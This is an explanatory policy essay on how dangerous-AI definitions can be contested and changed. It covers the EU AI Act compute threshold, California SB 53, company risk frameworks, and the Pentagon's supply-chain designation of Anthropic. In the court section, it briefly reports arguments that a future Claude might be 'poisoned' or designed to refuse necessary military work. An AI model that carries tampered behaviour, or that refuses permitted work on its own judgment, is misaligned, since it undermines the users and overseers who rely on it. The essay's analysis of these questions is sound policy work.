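A government could also ask randomly chosen citizens to draft a criterion. They have no agency to defend or election to win, so they may be freer than ministers to recommend a narrower definition. Ireland did something similar in 2023, when a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly selected people and a chair reviewed the country's drug policy. The assembly recommended treating possession for personal use mainly as a health matter, and a proposal to legalise cannabis fell one vote short.

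With a margin that small, a different random panel could have made a different recommendation. If 55 percent of the public supports a change, a random panel of 99 will have a majority for it only about 84 percent of the time. People who accept an invitation may also differ from those who decline. Organisers can balance the panel by age, sex and region, but not easily by interest in the subject.

Panels of citizens chosen by lot are better suited to setting the criteria for a threat than to deciding which groups meet them. Citizens can debate in public whether property damage should count as terrorism, but they would need security clearance to judge the intelligence on a particular group. They would also depend on officials to choose the witnesses and frame the question, so a panel that is not allowed to change the question has little protection against officials steering the outcome.

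A citizens' panel normally dissolves after it reports, so its members can no longer press for a response or explain what they meant. The Irish assembly could only make recommendations. A stronger version would require the legislature to vote on the panel's draft by a fixed date. A new panel would convene every few years, with access to the previous panel's evidence and reasons.

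## How AI rules define a dangerous model, and how the definition can be changed

A definition of a dangerous AI model can go out of date within a year or two, much faster than a definition of a dangerous chemical or armed group. The main definitions in force in late 2026 can be challenged or changed through different combinations of rebuttal, review and ordinary legislation.

| What the definition covers | Who can contest an entry | Who can change the criterion | Is the criterion harder to loosen than to tighten? |
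|---|---|---|---|
| The most capable models (EU) | The model's provider | The European Commission, unless Parliament or national governments object | No |
| High-risk uses of AI (EU) | The provider, by documenting why its system is an exception | The Commission, with the same check | Yes |
| Frontier models (California) | The developer, if the state sues | The state legislature | No |
| A company's own risk categories | Nobody outside the company | The company | No |
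| Supply-chain risks (US) | The excluded supplier | Congress | No |

### The EU's computing threshold

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". They must test these models for serious dangers, reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

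Capabilities are hard to judge before a model exists, so Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* also uses a proxy. It presumes a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the operations used in training is six times the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the model times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With the same number of tokens, a model with 120 billion parameters takes about 1.08 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold.

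The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text as amended to July 2026, sets out what happens next:

1. **Notification.** The provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. **Rebuttal.** With that notice, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It bears the burden of proof, so if it cannot support the argument well enough, the classification stands.
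3. **Designation.** The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists.
4. **Reassessment.** Six months after a designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider. It must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months.

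The right to reassessment covers only models that the Commission has designated individually. A provider whose model crossed the computing threshold can argue against the classification when it notifies the Commission, but Article 52 gives it no right to ask again later. This seems backwards, because a computing threshold is a cruder test than an individual decision and becomes less accurate over time. A model that matched the best in 2025 may be ordinary by 2027, even though its training computation hasn't changed.

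As with the American rule for terrorist organisations, the requirement to give new reasons does not help a provider whose model the Commission misjudged at the start. That provider would have to challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, normally within two months.

No provider is publicly known to have used the right of rebuttal or the right to reassessment. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the arguments it receives or its replies, so an unsuccessful attempt could easily stay private. Companies may also have little wish to try, because a firm that sells an advanced model gains nothing commercially by proving that the model is not among the most capable.

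The scientific panel can alert the Commission to models it has missed. Under *Article 90, EU AI Act*, an alert must identify the provider's point of contact and give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. Unlike the scientific advisers on chemical weapons, the panel can act without a request. But the Commission doesn't have to designate the model, and other researchers, users and rival companies have no equivalent right to trigger a decision.

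### Changing the threshold and the list of high-risk uses

The Commission can change the computing threshold through a delegated act, a rule it writes under powers the legislature has given it. It must do so when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make the threshold obsolete. It can also amend the annex of designation criteria by delegated act.

A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend to six. Changes to the chemical weapons schedules also take effect if no one objects. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. The procedure is the same whether the Commission raises the threshold or lowers it. The Commission's power to adopt these acts runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or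 the Council opposes renewal.

The Act lists high-risk uses of AI under eight headings, including education, employment and law enforcement. The Commission can add a use under one of these headings if it is at least as risky as those already there. To remove one, the Commission must find that the use no longer poses a significant risk, and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection in EU law. The second condition is hard to meet because lifting a safety rule nearly always lowers protection a little, so a use that never belonged on the list could stay there.

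Exempting a single system is easier. The provider can decide for itself that its product is an exception, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, as long as it documents the reasons. The listed use stays in place for other companies.

In 2026 the EU's legislators changed the rules directly through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025 and which was in force by late July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it delayed many of the high-risk duties, banned more kinds of AI and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The delay is 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, although the Commission can write AI requirements into the separate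 law on machines. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the provisional deal also exempted some AI systems from the high-risk duties if their failure would not endanger health or safety.

The official text marks no changes to Article 52, so the procedure for the most capable models appears to be unchanged. In a single vote, the legislature used the Omnibus to loosen some rules and tighten others, which it can do without meeting the conditions that bind the Commission. Much of the loosening left the criteria unchanged, but postponing the duties had the same practical effect, for a time, as removing every high-risk use from the list.

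### California's yearly advice

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold, and adds duties for developers with annual revenues above $500 million (Goodwin, 2025). These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes these as risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

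The law automatically covers every developer above the threshold, so no official designates developers or keeps a list of them. A developer cannot avoid this by arguing that its model is harmless, but it can dispute the figures in court if the state's attorney general sues. This approach is simple and hard to abuse, because officials cannot single out a company they dislike. However, if the criterion is mistaken, the mistake affects every developer above the threshold.

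SB 53 compensates for this by requiring a review of the criterion itself, which few other threat definitions have. As the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes, the state's Department of Technology must advise by 1 January 2027, and every year after, on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large developer. If the legislature ignores the advice, the old definitions stay. The review must therefore consider which companies the law covers, but it need not consider the definition of catastrophic risk, which determines the dangers the law counts.

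The California Legislature also found, in *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Someone who later argues that the law's threshold is too high can cite a reason the legislature has already accepted.

### Risk categories that companies write themselves

AI companies also have their own threat definitions. Their risk categories are the criteria, and the entries are the models that reach a dangerous level in any category. In December 2023 OpenAI published a Preparedness Framework with four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI promised not to release a model that still rated above "medium" in any category once safeguards were in place. In August 2024 it rated its model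 GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low for the other three.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracked. Under its new framework, it tracked only harms that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that downgrading deception was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive.

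OpenAI's new framework removed the rule that a high enough score for persuasion would stop a model's release. OpenAI reasonably argued that propaganda does its harm through many small uses over time, and that a company may learn more about this by watching for misuse than by testing a model once before release. But OpenAI set the new criteria for risk categories in the same document that applied them to persuasion, and nobody outside the company had a right to object beforehand.

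A company can add a category just as easily. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. That October, OpenAI began testing new models for users' emotional reliance on them, but as part of its standard safety tests rather than as a tracked category.

Outside rules have since limited the effect of OpenAI's decision. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI signed in 2025, signatories with the most capable models must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. SB 53 requires large developers that materially change their frameworks to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Critics therefore learn what changed and why, but they still have no forum in which the company must respond to their objections.

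### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used a threat definition against an AI company instead of a model. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". He warned that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke a law that treats a company as essential to national security and compels it to supply the government.

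Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded that this order had no basis in the statute.

The department made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March.

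| | Law of 2010 (section 3252) | Law of 2018 (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | The same kinds of act, and also "manipulate" it |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
| Position in November 2026 | Blocked by the court | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

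In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet the narrower definition. She reasoned that the 2010 law was about covert acts and hacking, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. The department's case rested on a four-page memo warning that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach a model once the department had installed it, and government lawyers argued instead that a future version might be "poisoned". Lin answered that many software suppliers could tamper with an update if they wanted to. Anthropic differed from them in that it had asked questions and publicly criticised the department's position.

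Lin also found that the department had skipped the safeguards that limit this power. The law requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure would be enough and to explain the alternatives to Congress, but nothing in the record discussed any alternatives. The department's rules call for a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract, wrote it. The day after the designation, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government was punishing the company for its speech. She left the department free to buy AI from other companies.

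In the case under the 2018 law, however, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the challenge. The court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in an active military conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

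In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a detailed account of the opinion. The majority held that the wider definition does not require a bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department could not keep using old versions forever. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that the company might design Claude to refuse work it considered necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

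Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the verbs around it, such as "sabotage", and thought it required deliberate subversion and deceit. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her warning is the strongest point against the ruling. Every AI developer shapes its models through training, so nearly all of them could meet the majority's definition, and the secretary would decide which ones to exclude. In the Palestine Action case, the British courts also faced a broad criterion combined with a free choice about when to apply it. The majority's best answer is that the 2018 law does have broader wording than the law Lin ruled on, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's ruling.

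The majority also excused the lack of advance notice. The department had sent Anthropic its evidence on 19 March, considered the reply and stood by its decision in June, so the judges reasoned that an earlier hearing would have made no difference. That reasoning lets whoever makes a designation make up for skipping a hearing by rejecting the objections afterwards. Lin had refused to make a similar assumption under the 2010 law, because Hegseth might have decided differently with fuller information.

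On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a small sample for a forecast.

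For now, Anthropic has beaten one designation and remains excluded under the other. An official who can apply two overlapping criteria can lose on the narrower one and still exclude the company. The 2018 law requires the head of an agency to review such exclusions every year, but in this case the secretary would be reviewing his own decision. Only Congress can change either definition.

### Frozen thresholds and captured revisions

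As technology improves, a fixed computing threshold can miss capable models and capture ordinary ones. Suppose that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of ability each year. A model that needed 10^25 operations in 2024 would need only 2.5 × 10^24 in 2026 and about 6 × 10^23 in 2028, so an equally capable new model would fall well below the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware lifts a growing number of ordinary models over it. Only a few models had reached the threshold when EU negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, but by June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30.

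Raising the threshold would exempt the ordinary models but miss even more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse, so no single number solves both problems for long. The EU can handle this tradeoff better than California because the Commission can raise the threshold and then designate smaller models individually, while California can use only the threshold.

Frequent revision also risks letting the regulated companies control the process. They know the most about their models, and officials depend on them for much of the evidence. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the EU to pause parts of the AI Act for two years, and a year later the Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties by 12 to 16 months. This doesn't prove that the companies controlled the decision, because the technical standards they needed to comply were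 also running late, which was a good reason for some delay.

Governments can distort a definition too. The Pentagon was Anthropic's customer when it applied a security label to the company during a dispute over contract terms. A rule against industry influence would not have prevented this. It would help more to bar any company or department with a stake in the result from assessing the risk, and to publish the evidence for every change to the definition.

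Revision should also allow the rules to be loosened as well as tightened. The EU's scientific panel can warn the Commission that a dangerous model is missing from the list, but it has no equivalent power to report that a listed model no longer belongs there. If the panel had both powers, and the Commission had to answer within a fixed time, providers would not be the only ones arguing for looser rules.
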